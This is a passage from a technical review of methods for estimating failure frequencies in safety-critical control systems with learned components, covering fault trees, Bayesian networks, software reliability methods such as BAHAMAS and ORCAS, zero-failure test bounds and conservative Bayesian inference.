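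The merged tree needs correction before it can be used in calculations, and Bolbot and colleagues give seven rules for this. One rule, which they applied to six of the ten unsafe control actions, splits the action from its context and joins the two under an AND gate. An example is "The controller does not start the standby pump when the other pump has failed". With their input data, a pump fails 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour and software omits a required action on 5 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, so the combination occurs about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The standby pump is far more likely to be unavailable because it has itself failed unnoticed.

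Another rule is to move a shared cause higher up the tree. Suppose two unsafe control actions under an AND gate can each result from the same faulty sensor, which has a failure probability of 10⁻³. One sensor fault is enough to cause both actions, so the correct figure is 10⁻³, not the 10⁻⁶ obtained by treating the actions as independent.

**The numbers.** Bolbot and colleagues assumed constant failure rates for hardware, and inspections and repairs that find and correct every fault. Their main inputs came from very different sources:

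| Basic event | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a wrong action | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 2006 handbook on safety systems |
| Software omits a required action | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per demand | Same handbook |
| Controller hardware fails | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | Same handbook |
| Pump fails | 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | Offshore equipment handbook |
| Piping fails | 7.88 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | Two student theses on scrubbers |
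| Injection nozzles fail | 4.58 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | Same theses |
| Emissions sensor fails | 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | The bachelor's thesis of the two |
| Crew does not act | 1.0 × 10⁻³ per demand | Guidance in IEC 61511, the process-industry standard |
| Engine power rises significantly | 0.1 per hour | Cruise ship operating profile |

Technicians test the emissions sensor every 5,000 hours. By the formula for hidden failures, its average probability of being out of order is 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ × 5,000 / 2 = 0.0345. The published result then follows almost exactly from a short product:

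5.6 × 10⁻⁵ × (0.0345 + 0.001) ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Bolbot and colleagues calculated the failure rate for the basic design and three alternatives. They ranked the causes by the Fussell–Vesely measure, the share of the total failure rate that would disappear if a given basic event never occurred.

| Design | Breaches per hour | Operating years per breach | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor tested every 5,000 hours | 1.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 | Sensor failure (97%) |
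| Sensor monitored continuously | 5.68 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,000 | Crew error (99%) |
| Scrubber unit diagnosed automatically | 1.44 × 10⁻⁶ | 79 | Sensor failure (97%) |
| Two sensors | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ | 930 | Failure of both sensors (54%) |

In the basic design, the software errors of wrongly closing the valves and wrongly stopping a pump come next, at 18 per cent each. The injection nozzles follow at 16 per cent and the piping at 14 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because every breach requires both a scrubber failure and a failed safeguard.

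Bolbot and colleagues also used Birnbaum's measure, which is how much the result changes when one basic event's probability changes slightly. The nozzles and the venturi, a narrowed section of the scrubber, rank highest by that measure. An engineer who wants to know which part to improve first would look at the Fussell–Vesely shares, where the sensor clearly ranks highest.

The comparison between designs is more useful than the absolute rates. The sensor accounts for 97 per cent of the basic result, and its failure rate comes from a bachelor's thesis. If the true rate were three times higher, breaches would be almost three times as frequent, but monitoring the sensor would still be the best of the three improvements. Bolbot and colleagues describe the improvement from monitoring as "several orders of magnitude", but it is a factor of 35 in their own figures. The result for two sensors is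 the square of 0.0345 plus the crew's error probability, so it leaves out sensor failures from a shared cause.

In the published shares, the nozzles and the venturi also contribute twice what their listed failure rates would give, probably because each appears at two places in the tree. If both places refer to the same physical failure, the total is about 12 per cent too high. That error is minor here, but the correction rules should remove this kind of repetition.

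Bolbot and colleagues argue that their tree is more accurate than those in the two student theses, which left out the emissions sensor, the crew and several software errors. Leaving out the sensor was a serious omission. However, Bolbot and colleagues did not compare their new total with recorded breaches, so its accuracy is untested.

### The scrubber with a learned component

Bolbot and colleagues do not describe any part of the scrubber as learned. The closest to a learned component is the optional diagnosis function, which monitors the scrubber unit through pressure measurements. They treat it as a model and assume that it misses one failure in ten, a figure they call "rather conservative". The calculation needs this miss rate whether engineers write the model by hand or train it on data.

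A learned controller would change the basic events for wrongly closing valves, wrongly stopping pumps and misjudging the water flow. The handbook rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is for software in conventional safety systems, so it is not evidence about a neural network. The analyst would have to replace it with a sum over contexts, such as a sudden rise in engine power or an unusual fuel, multiplying the frequency of each context by the probability of a wrong action in it. If the network wrongly closed the valves at ten times the handbook rate, breaches in the basic design would rise from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

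The alarm would be harder to analyze if its sensor were replaced by a network that estimated emissions from other measurements. The formula for hidden failures would no longer apply, since the network does not wear out. The analyst would instead need the probability that the network fails to report excessive emissions when the scrubber has failed. Scrubber failures are rare, so the training data may contain few or none, and an error rate measured in normal operation would cover the wrong cases. If the network missed one in ten of these failures, breaches would be nearly three times as frequent as in the basic design.

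The basic events for the pumps, piping, nozzles and communication lines would stay the same, but the structure of the tree might change. If the learned controller and the learned alarm both used the fuel-flow measurement, one wrong value could cause the excess emissions and hide them from the alarm. The analyst would then have to move that cause above the AND gate.

### Hybrid causal logic

Moving shared causes by hand works for a small system, but hybrid causal logic offers a more general way to represent them. The manuscript of *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* (Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 95 papers published up to October 2025, describes the method as three layers. Event sequence diagrams at the top model the scenarios, fault trees below them give the probability of each branch, and Bayesian networks at the bottom represent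 events that depend on one another.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows run from each event to those whose probability it affects. Each event has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of the events that influence it. In the tank, arrows could run from foam to both the network's low reading and a sticking float. Suppose residue makes the float stick in one foamy filling in five instead of one in 100. The cut set with foam then contributes 2 × 10⁻⁶ overflows per hour instead of the 10⁻⁷ obtained by multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent.

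To solve the model, software converts all three layers into a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on whether each basic event occurs. The paths through the graph are mutually exclusive, so the analyst can add their probabilities without the rare-event approximation. This helps when contexts are common. Darkness, for instance, is present about half the time, and the approximation can be poor if the cut sets that contain it also have high probabilities.

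Hybrid causal logic suits the split between context and action because a context can be one event that influences several components. But it can require a lot of data. A learned component whose errors depend on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a table with 1,024 entries unless the analyst simplifies it, and many combinations of conditions may never occur in testing. Like ordinary fault trees, the method is static, which limits its use for loops in which errors build up over time.

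### Component fault and deficiency trees

A standard fault tree does not easily represent a network that works as built but performs badly in certain conditions. Carmakers treat such cases as a matter of "safety of the intended functionality", which the standard ISO 21448 covers. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains the standard's two main terms. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance, and a triggering condition is the feature of a situation that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour.

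Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a 2023 conference presentation for Siemens, adds these ideas to component fault trees. Each component has its own small tree, with connections for failures that enter from other components and those it passes on. Engineers can build the small trees separately, reuse them, and join them into a tree for the whole system. Zeller's component fault and deficiency trees also contain "deficiencies", each a weakness combined with the conditions that trigger it.

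Zeller applied the method to a small rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It measures distance with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians in camera images with the neural network YOLO, and combines the two. The hazards were a collision and an unintended stop. The analysis yields minimal cut sets that can mix faults with deficiencies, so one might pair a broken ultrasonic sensor with poor pedestrian detection at dusk. Engineers can use these sets to find hazards that lack sufficient protection.

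Of these cases, the rover analysis comes closest to a fault tree for a control loop with a learned component, but it does not estimate a frequency. Zeller states that no approach yet existed for quantifying deficiencies and suggests Bayesian networks as a possibility.

Part of the difficulty is that a deficiency combines a context with a wrong response, so a single probability for it hides the two numbers that the calculation needs. Zeller notes that it is sometimes better to model the weakness and the triggering condition as separate elements. A frequency calculation should separate them as a rule. An analyst can use the rover's operating records to estimate how often it meets a pedestrian at dusk, and use tests to estimate the share of those pedestrians that the network misses. The tests may still not represent the dusk scenes that the rover will meet.

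### Which combinations exist

The manuscript of the review by Morozov and colleagues, which covers 92 papers up to 2023, lists about 20 combinations of methods. Several join event trees with fault trees, or fault trees with Bayesian networks. Four include STPA, and only one of these produces probabilities. It identifies the scenarios with STPA and quantifies them with stochastic Petri nets, which model parallel processes with random delays. Of the other three, one combines STPA with a conventional failure analysis, one with formal verification, and one with fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a running system or simulation.

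Morozov and colleagues say their list leaves out several known combinations with STPA, including some with fault trees. The scrubber method is not in the table, although Bolbot is one of the reviewers.

Only five of the 92 papers address the special difficulties of assessing learned components. One models a robot trained by reinforcement learning as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition, and uses the model to calculate the robot's dependability. Another is the paper that combines STPA with fault injection. The Petri-net study, which takes STPA results through to probabilities, is not among the papers on AI components. For automated driving, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a method that combines fault trees with event trees, and a separate STPA-based method that produces safety requirements for learned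 perception. Neither review describes a study that starts with a learned component's unsafe control actions and works through event sequences and fault trees to a system failure frequency.

Morozov and colleagues rate STPA, event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks all as "not advantageous" for AI components, and give fault injection their highest rating. This is too harsh on fault trees if the goal is to estimate how often the system fails. An analyst cannot use a fault tree to explain why a network misreads foam, but still needs one, or something equivalent, to calculate how the misreading affects a tank with a float switch. Engineers can inject faults by feeding false levels to the controller, which shows them which errors lead to an overflow but not how often the network makes those errors. Morozov and colleagues also acknowledge that fault injection cannot guarantee covering every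 failure scenario.

They identify a lack of data for risk models generally. Published component data often give one rate for "sensor failure" without distinguishing a sensor that sends nothing from one that is stuck at a plausible value. A more detailed model represents the system better but needs more inputs, and errors in those inputs can cancel the gain. The same trade-off applies to contexts. Dividing "poor visibility" into fog, foam, glare and dirt represents a network's failures more closely, but each new context needs its own frequency and error probability, estimated from fewer observations.

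## Estimating failure probability from development records and defect data

A fault tree that contains software needs a number for events such as "the controller sends a wrong command". Bolbot and colleagues took theirs from a handbook, which gives every program of the same kind the same rate, however carefully its developers worked. Analysts can instead estimate the number from how likely people were to make mistakes during development, how thoroughly colleagues reviewed the work, and which defects testers found. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, developed two such methods, BAHAMAS and ORCAS, for conventional software in the digital control systems of nuclear plants.

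### BAHAMAS

BAHAMAS (Bayesian and Human-reliability-analysis-aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software) is an Idaho National Laboratory method for software with little test or operating data, such as a program in early development. It assumes that human errors during development cause software failures, so analysts can use error probabilities from human reliability analysis, a field that mostly studies plant operators.

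*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method in detail. The analyst divides development into six stages: concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation and maintenance. They then list the tasks in each stage and decide which kinds of error each task is prone to.

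| Kind of error | Median probability per task | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding a new problem | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 |
| Misunderstanding a simpler, well-defined problem | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| Leaving something out | 3 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| Doing something wrong | 3 × 10⁻³ | 5 |
| Either leaving something out or doing something wrong | 6 × 10⁻³ | 5 |

The error factor describes the uncertainty. A factor of 30 means that the 95th percentile is 30 times the median.

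These values come from THERP, a handbook method for estimating operator errors in nuclear plants. Shorthill and colleagues found no human reliability method made for software development, so they assume that defining a software project resembles diagnosing an abnormal event in a plant. The value of 3 × 10⁻³ is the handbook's default when it has no more suitable value. Even for ordinary software, the inputs therefore rest on analogy rather than on measured programmer error rates.

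A Bayesian network links the errors in each stage, the reviews, the types of defect that remain and the resulting failures. Once the analyst has entered the reviews, the calculation for one stage reduces to two formulas:

P(defects in the stage) = sum of the error probabilities of its tasks

P(type i remains) = P(defects in the stage) × G × e^(−4 × TC × R)

G is the expected share of defect type i, which Shorthill and colleagues estimate from about 5,100 defects recorded in earlier projects. TC is trigger coverage, the share of relevant conditions that reviewers considered, such as rare situations or the flow of the program's logic. R is the average number of reviews per task. A defect type remains in the finished software if at least one of the six stages leaves it there. The last step converts defects into failures:

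P(failure mode x) = sum over the defect types of P(x | type i) × P(type i)

The failure modes are the four types of unsafe control action from STPA. For example, an algorithm defect (a faulty procedure inside the program) has a 0.217 probability of making the software omit a required action and a 0.525 probability of making it carry out a harmful one.

Suppose the tank's valve controller is an ordinary program and its implementation took ten tasks, each with an error probability of 6 × 10⁻³. The chance of defects in that stage is 0.06. Algorithm defects made up 53 per cent of the defects found in past code inspections. With two reviews and a trigger coverage of 0.8, the chance that an algorithm defect remains is 0.06 × 0.53 × e^(−6.4), or about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by 0.217 gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for an omitted action. With only one review, the result would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 25 times higher.

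The number of reviews therefore matters more than almost anything else the analyst enters. At full coverage, each extra review divides the result by 55, which is optimistic if the second reviewer tends to miss the same defects as the first. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exponential formula and that another could be used. Their uncertainty ranges do not account for this choice.

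More basically, the calculation leaves out how often a defect takes effect. Shorthill and colleagues set the activation probability to one, so any software that contains a defect counts as failing. In the terms of the first section, they estimate whether the set F of failing inputs is empty, and omit P(x), the probability that such an input arrives. If a defect needs an input that occurs in one demand in 10,000, the calculation overstates its contribution by a factor of 10,000. They list activation as future work.

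In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use BAHAMAS to estimate the probability of a software failure in a digital reactor trip system, which shuts a reactor down when measurements cross their limits. The unsafe control action, in which a processor fails to send its trip signal, was identified with a variant of STPA for systems with redundant channels. The estimated probability of this failure is 1.871 × 10⁻⁴.

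That figure comes from an earlier version of the method with a different last step:

failure probability = φ × P(faults in this software)

The factor φ is the failure probability of similar existing software divided by the probability that such software contains faults. It serves as an average activation probability taken from older systems, so the result depends directly on the failure probability assumed for those systems. In a case study in *A novel approach for software reliability analysis*, BAHAMAS results agreed with values in the literature, but this is weak support if the method starts from such a value.

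*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) put the software estimates into a fault tree for the whole trip system and obtained a failure probability of 1.270 × 10⁻⁶. Most of this probability came from mechanical failure of the control rods to drop, and software contributed little. For a tank whose level depends on one learned estimator, an error in the software estimate would affect the result much more.

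### ORCAS

ORCAS, or Orthogonal-defect Classification for Assessing Software Reliability, is for software that developers have already tested. It builds on an industry scheme that sorts defects into classes such as algorithm, checking, assignment and timing. The classes are "orthogonal" because each defect belongs to only one. How a programmer fixes a defect determines its class. For example, if the fix adds a check for division by zero, the defect is a checking defect.

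Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis*, linked these classes to unsafe control actions with 402 defect reports from five open-source projects. They determined each defect's class and then the way it affected users, and counted how often each class led to each type of unsafe action. The final formula has the same form as in BAHAMAS, but the probability of each defect class comes from testing. If there are enough data, the analyst fits a reliability growth model, which predicts the remaining defects from the rate at which testers have been finding them. Otherwise the analyst uses a bound:

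P(defect class) ≈ defects found in the class / testing effort

Chen and colleagues applied this bound to a sensor from a university drone laboratory that measures air pressure and temperature. In 10,687 tests of three software functions, testers had found eight defects, two in the algorithm class and six in the checking class. The sensor reports values instead of giving commands, so the failure modes were missing, mistimed and wrong readings. The total was 5.854 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, nearly 60 times the upper limit for the lowest safety integrity level in continuous operation.

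Nobody had recorded the testing time, so Chen and colleagues calculated this rate by assuming one hour of effort per test. If each test instead represented one second of operation, the same eight defects would give about two failures per hour. The tests also included deliberately invalid inputs, such as negative buffer sizes, which may never occur in flight. Programmers fix the defects they find, so the count describes the software before repair. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a maximum because they reason that further testing only removes defects. They mention more than 10,000 hours of flight, which would produce about six failures at the estimated rate, but they do not report how many occurred.

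The method also records what the testers left out. Tests targeted only five of the sensor's ten main requirements, and none covered heavy workloads or configuration changes. This record is more useful than the hourly failure rate to a developer deciding what to do next.

### The automatic classification test

Shorthill and colleagues estimate that classifying about 1,000 defect reports by hand takes five to ten minutes per report. In 2024 they tested whether a language model called Lbl2Vec could do part of this work by assigning each report to one of the four types of unsafe control action. Lbl2Vec represents words and documents as points in the same space and assigns each document to the topic whose keywords are closest to it.

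Lbl2Vec was trained on 4,096 defect reports from three database programs. Two researchers separately classified 100 of these reports into four types and agreed on 85. The most frequent words in those 85 became the keywords for each type. Lbl2Vec then matched the researchers' classification on 66 of the 85, but this test favors Lbl2Vec because its keywords came from the same reports.

The harder test used OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that steers a car from dashboard-camera video and uses neural networks. Shorthill and colleagues collected 107 closed reports with the label "bug". One researcher could assign 86 of them to a type of unsafe control action:

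| Type of unsafe control action | Reports, by the researcher's classification | Matched by Lbl2Vec | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required action not provided | 32 | 26 | 0.75 |
| Harmful action provided | 42 | 32 | 0.68 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | 5 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Too long or too short | 7 | 2 | 0.05 |
| All | 86 | 63 | 0.64 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The published scores all correspond to a chance agreement of 25 per cent, as if the four types were equally common. But the researcher put 86 per cent of the OpenPilot reports into two types. If Lbl2Vec assigned the types in similar proportions, chance agreement would be about 39 per cent and the overall kappa about 0.56. Timing and duration errors, which can be critical in a control loop, were too rare in the sample to test properly.

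The tables that convert defect classes into failure modes are a bigger concern for a frequency calculation. The table for BAHAMAS gives a probability of 0.525 that an algorithm defect leads to a harmful action. Another table in the same publication, also from manual classification, gives 0.137. The choice of table doesn't change the total software failure probability, because each defect still leads to some failure mode, but it changes the contribution of algorithm defects to "the controller opens the inlet when the tank is full" almost fourfold. The counts behind the automatic table are also inconsistent. Shorthill and colleagues list 1,673 reports of omitted actions, but their breakdown by defect class adds up to 2,451.

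The test also does not show that the method works for learned components, because Shorthill and colleagues do not say whether the OpenPilot defects lay in the neural networks or in the code around them. They sorted 63 of the 107 reports into the algorithm class and 31 into four other classes, including timing, and left 13 as unclassified or irrelevant. A camera driver that drops frames and a network that misses a lane marking could both produce a bug report about steering, but only the driver defect has a repair that fits the scheme. Chen and colleagues had also used some OpenPilot reports for their 2022 table, so OpenPilot was not new to the method.

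### Applying the methods to a trained network

Part of a learned component is ordinary software. In the tank example, conventional code crops the camera image, passes it to the network and sends the estimated level to the controller. An analyst could apply BAHAMAS or ORCAS to that code and give its failure a basic event, but the network's misreadings need a separate one.

Suppose the network reads far too low in foam. Engineers would collect images of foam and retrain it, because no line of code is wrong and no single weight can be identified as faulty. ORCAS has no class for that repair. An analyst could add a class called "training defect", but the defect count would then depend on whether the analyst treated foam, froth and a few bubbles as one defect or three.

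The first formula in BAHAMAS is hard to apply to machine-learned components because its tables have no error probabilities for collecting data, labelling them, training a network or choosing between trained versions. Substituting the default value does not help, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the work into tasks. If a team labels 50,000 images and each label has an error probability of 3 × 10⁻³, the sum is 150, which cannot be a probability. If the analyst treats all the labelling as a single task, the result is 3 × 10⁻³. The number of errors is also a poor guide to their effect. A network may learn well despite 150 scattered labelling errors, but if a technician reads the sight glass from the wrong angle, that one mistake shifts every label.

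Selection fits even less well, because it can make a network look better than it is without anyone omitting a step or doing anything wrong. Developers often train many versions and keep the one with the best test score, which may be partly luck. Reviewers can check a sample of labels or look for missing conditions in the data, but they cannot follow a network's logic as they would a program's, so there is no reason to expect the exponential formula to describe what they catch.

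The most serious error comes from assuming that the activation probability is one. Nearly every network gets some inputs wrong, so the probability that a network contains a "defect" is close to one. The estimated failure probability is then also close to one, however good the network is.

To get a useful figure, the analyst has to restore the frequency of the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team in ten forgets foam when collecting images. A network trained without foam misreads one foamy filling in five, and a network trained with it misreads one in 1,000. If foam appears in one filling in 2,000, the average probability of a misreading in foam is

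1/2,000 × (0.1 × 1/5 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per filling

If the analyst followed BAHAMAS and counted the oversight as a failure, the figure would be 0.1, nearly 10,000 times higher. Even the corrected average describes development teams in general, whereas any particular network has a probability of either 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁷. The analyst can find out which applies by checking the training set for foam. Development records are more useful for answering such specific questions than for supplying an average error rate.

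Bao and colleagues mention a suggestion to use their wider framework for control systems that contain learned models. But when Shorthill and colleagues analysed such a system in 2024, they assessed the learned part with a method that compares new inputs with the training data, rather than with BAHAMAS or ORCAS.

### Evidence needed for calibration

Calibration would start with error rates for the development tasks. Independent auditors could relabel random samples from many projects and record how often the original labels were wrong, and whether the errors were scattered or shared a cause. At 3 errors per 1,000 tasks, they would need about 3,300 comparable tasks to see ten errors. An oversight such as forgetting foam happens at most once per project, so even if one team in ten made it, they would need around 100 projects to see ten cases.

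The effect of reviews is easier to measure. Investigators could plant known faults in a data set, such as mislabelled images or a missing weather condition, and count how many the reviewers find. Repeating this with a second group of reviewers would show whether another review removes the same share of the remaining faults.

Developers would then have to connect development errors to behaviour in use. They could train several networks with a given error and several without it, and compare their failure rates in each context. Several are necessary because two training runs on the same data can produce networks that fail on different inputs. Finally, they would have to trace failures in operation to data, training, selection or surrounding code, and record how many demands the system received. A collection of bug reports does not include the number of demands. The 107 OpenPilot reports can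 show which kinds of failure people reported, but calculating a failure rate would also require the distance driven.

### Occurrence ratings for machine learning

Many engineering teams use ratings when they lack probabilities. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list what can go wrong at each step and rate how severe each failure's effect would be, how often it is likely to occur and how easily someone would detect it. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe a version for machine learning, with examples from autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a stage for defining the problem and analysing system-level hazards, and another for constructing the correct answers or rewards used in training. They also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones were ambiguous for machine-learning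 development.

This covers the tasks that BAHAMAS lacks, but an occurrence rating is ordinal, so a failure rated 8 should be more common than one rated 4, though not necessarily twice as common. Multiplying ratings can therefore mislead. For example, if a rating of 2 meant a probability of 10⁻⁵ and each further step multiplied the probability by ten, two independent events rated 2 and 6 would occur together with a probability of 10⁻⁶. For two independent events rated 3 and 4, the probability would be 10⁻⁷, although the product of the ratings is 12 in both cases.

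Even if each rating had a probability range, the analyst would still need to know what the probability refers to. "Labelling errors occur in one project in ten" and "the network misreads one filling in ten" could receive the same rating, but only the second can go directly into the tank's fault tree. Teams would also have to compare past ratings with recorded failures to check that events they rated as rare were in fact rare.

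## Estimating failure probability from tests and operating experience

Development records can suggest where a network is weak, but they don't show how often it fails. The direct way to measure that is to run the network on many demands and count the failures. A component good enough for a safety function will often not fail at all during a test, so the analyst has to work out what can be inferred about its failure probability from a test without failures.

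### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. If the demands are independent and come from the operational profile, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of successes would be very unlikely if p were large, so the analyst rejects every value of p that gives the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest remaining value is the 95 per cent upper bound:

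(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln(0.05) = −2.996, and the approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a loop that runs continuously, the same argument gives a failure rate of at most 3/T after T hours without a failure.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | Time on one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | About 3,000 demands | 62 days, for a tank filled twice an hour |
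| 1 failure in a million demands | About 3 million demands | 171 years, for the same tank |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Running many copies at once reduces the calendar time needed but not the total operating hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years to support the last claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit with a Bayesian argument. An analyst who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for T hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another T hours. A year without failure is therefore little reason to expect a thousand more years without one.

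A good component can also fail the test. A component that fails on average once in 10,000 demands is ten times better than the first claim requires, but it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 demands. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the analyst would then need about 4,700 demands to support the same claim.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The bound is valid only if the demands are independent, the test represents the operational profile, failures are reliably recognised, and the component stays the same.

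Whether demands are independent depends on what the analyst counts as a demand. Successive images of the same sight glass are nearly identical, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of images from different fillings. A target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for the tank requires 300,000 hours without a failure, about 34 years, whether the analyst counts 600,000 fillings or a billion readings. An analyst who treated 600,000 single readings as separate fillings would wrongly end the test after a week.

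A test on clear glass bounds the failure probability only for clear glass. The overall failure probability can depend heavily on the mix of inputs. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), for example, the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. It would fail on about 13 per cent of requests if nine in ten resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, and on about 41 per cent if those proportions were reversed.

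The third assumption is that the judge detects every failure. The judge may be a person, a second instrument or a program that compares each output with the correct answer. If it misses a share m of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(n(1 − m)), so missing half of them doubles the bound. An error shared by the judge and the training labels is worse, because no number of tests will reveal it. This happens, for example, when the technician who labelled the training images from the wrong angle also judges the test.

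### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound uses only the test results. An analyst who has other reasons to trust a component can express them as a prior distribution, which describes how likely each value of p is before testing, and then update it with the results. But analysts can rarely justify a whole distribution, and if they choose one for convenience, they may assume more than they know.

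Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements of belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴". Many priors are consistent with such a statement. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method covers all of these priors and reports the result that least supports the reliability claim.

In the simplest case, the analyst has a prior confidence θ that p is at most ε, and wants to show that p is at most a less demanding value b. The worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above b, where the component misses the target but fails as rarely as possible. After n successes, the confidence that p is at most b is then at least

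θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁴, the number of failure-free demands needed for 95 per cent confidence depends strongly on θ:

| Prior confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴ | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the analyst has good grounds for a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the conservative method needs less than a third of the 3,000 demands that the zero-failure bound requires. At 50 per cent it needs more than 3,000, and at 95 per cent the analyst has assumed the conclusion before testing.

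With this method, the analyst must justify the prior confidence with evidence from elsewhere, and that evidence may provide most of the support for the claim. Extreme targets also remain impractical to demonstrate. An analyst who is 90 per cent confident that a failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still needs about 95,000 years of failure-free operation to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Under the worst prior, a single failure leaves no confidence in the claim. The statement "p is at most 10⁻⁴" allows p to be zero, so that prior can put the whole 90 per cent on a component that never fails, and one failure rules that component out. To avoid this, the analyst has to add another belief, such as a smallest plausible value for p. That should be easy for a neural network, since nearly every network gets some inputs wrong.

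Researchers have extended the method in ways that matter for control loops:

- *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent.
- Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will get through a given number of future demands without failing. An operator may find this more useful than a bound on p.
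- *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives false alarms and missed detections separate probabilities. In a car, one may cause needless braking and the other a collision, so they belong to different basic events. However, the model treats each use of the classifier as an independent demand, which is hard to defend for consecutive video frames.

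### Dividing the input space into cells

For a learned component, the prior confidence needs a source. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method developed partly to supply this prior knowledge. It also connects the method to a hazard analysis and a fault tree, so it covers more of the frequency calculation than most other work.

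Dong and colleagues' main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. The neural network YOLOv3 detects six kinds of object in camera images, a planner chooses a path, and a conventional controller drives the thrusters. They used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers go through each data flow and ask what would happen if, for example, a value were wrong, late or missing. They found that a misclassified object could lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. They wrote out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence and joined the chains into fault trees. In one tree, the top event is that the vehicle comes too close to an asset, and misclassification is a basic event.

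An analyst can work through such a tree backwards, from a tolerable frequency for the top event to a limit for the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator accepts one such approach in 10,000 hours. The vehicle passes five assets an hour, and acoustic guidance fails to correct one misclassification in 20. Then

allowed misclassification probability = 10⁻⁴ / (5 × 1/20) = 4 × 10⁻⁴ per asset

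Dong and colleagues did not reach this step because they had no numerical target for the top event. They suggest requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as human divers and remote operators, but note that data on human performance may be lacking. Their fault tree therefore provides no limit to compare with the network's estimated failure probability.

**Estimating the probability.** Dong and colleagues divide the input space into small cells and calculate

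λ = sum of Opᵢ × λᵢ over all cells

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies, and λ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. This is the operational-profile sum from the first section, grouped by cell.

They demonstrated the calculation on points in a unit square, each belonging to one of two classes. In the data, points of different classes were at least 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004 and assumed that every input in a cell has the same correct label. To estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, they used kernel density estimation, which spreads each data point into a small bump and adds up the bumps. They then drew random inputs within each cell and counted the misclassifications.

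If all the data points in a cell have the same label, the method assigns that label to the whole cell. If their labels differ, it counts every input in the cell as a failure, which is cautious. For an empty cell, it takes the network's most frequent answer as the correct label. This is not cautious, because if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell, the method counts no failures there.

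An image has far too many pixels for a full grid, so Dong and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (eight for the underwater vehicle). They estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, then sample a limited number of images, test small pixel disturbances around each, and weight the results by the profile.

| Data | Network's training | Error on ordinary test data | Estimated λ |
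|---|---|---|---|
| Points, first example | Normal | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | Normal | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | Normal | 0.79% | 0.52% |
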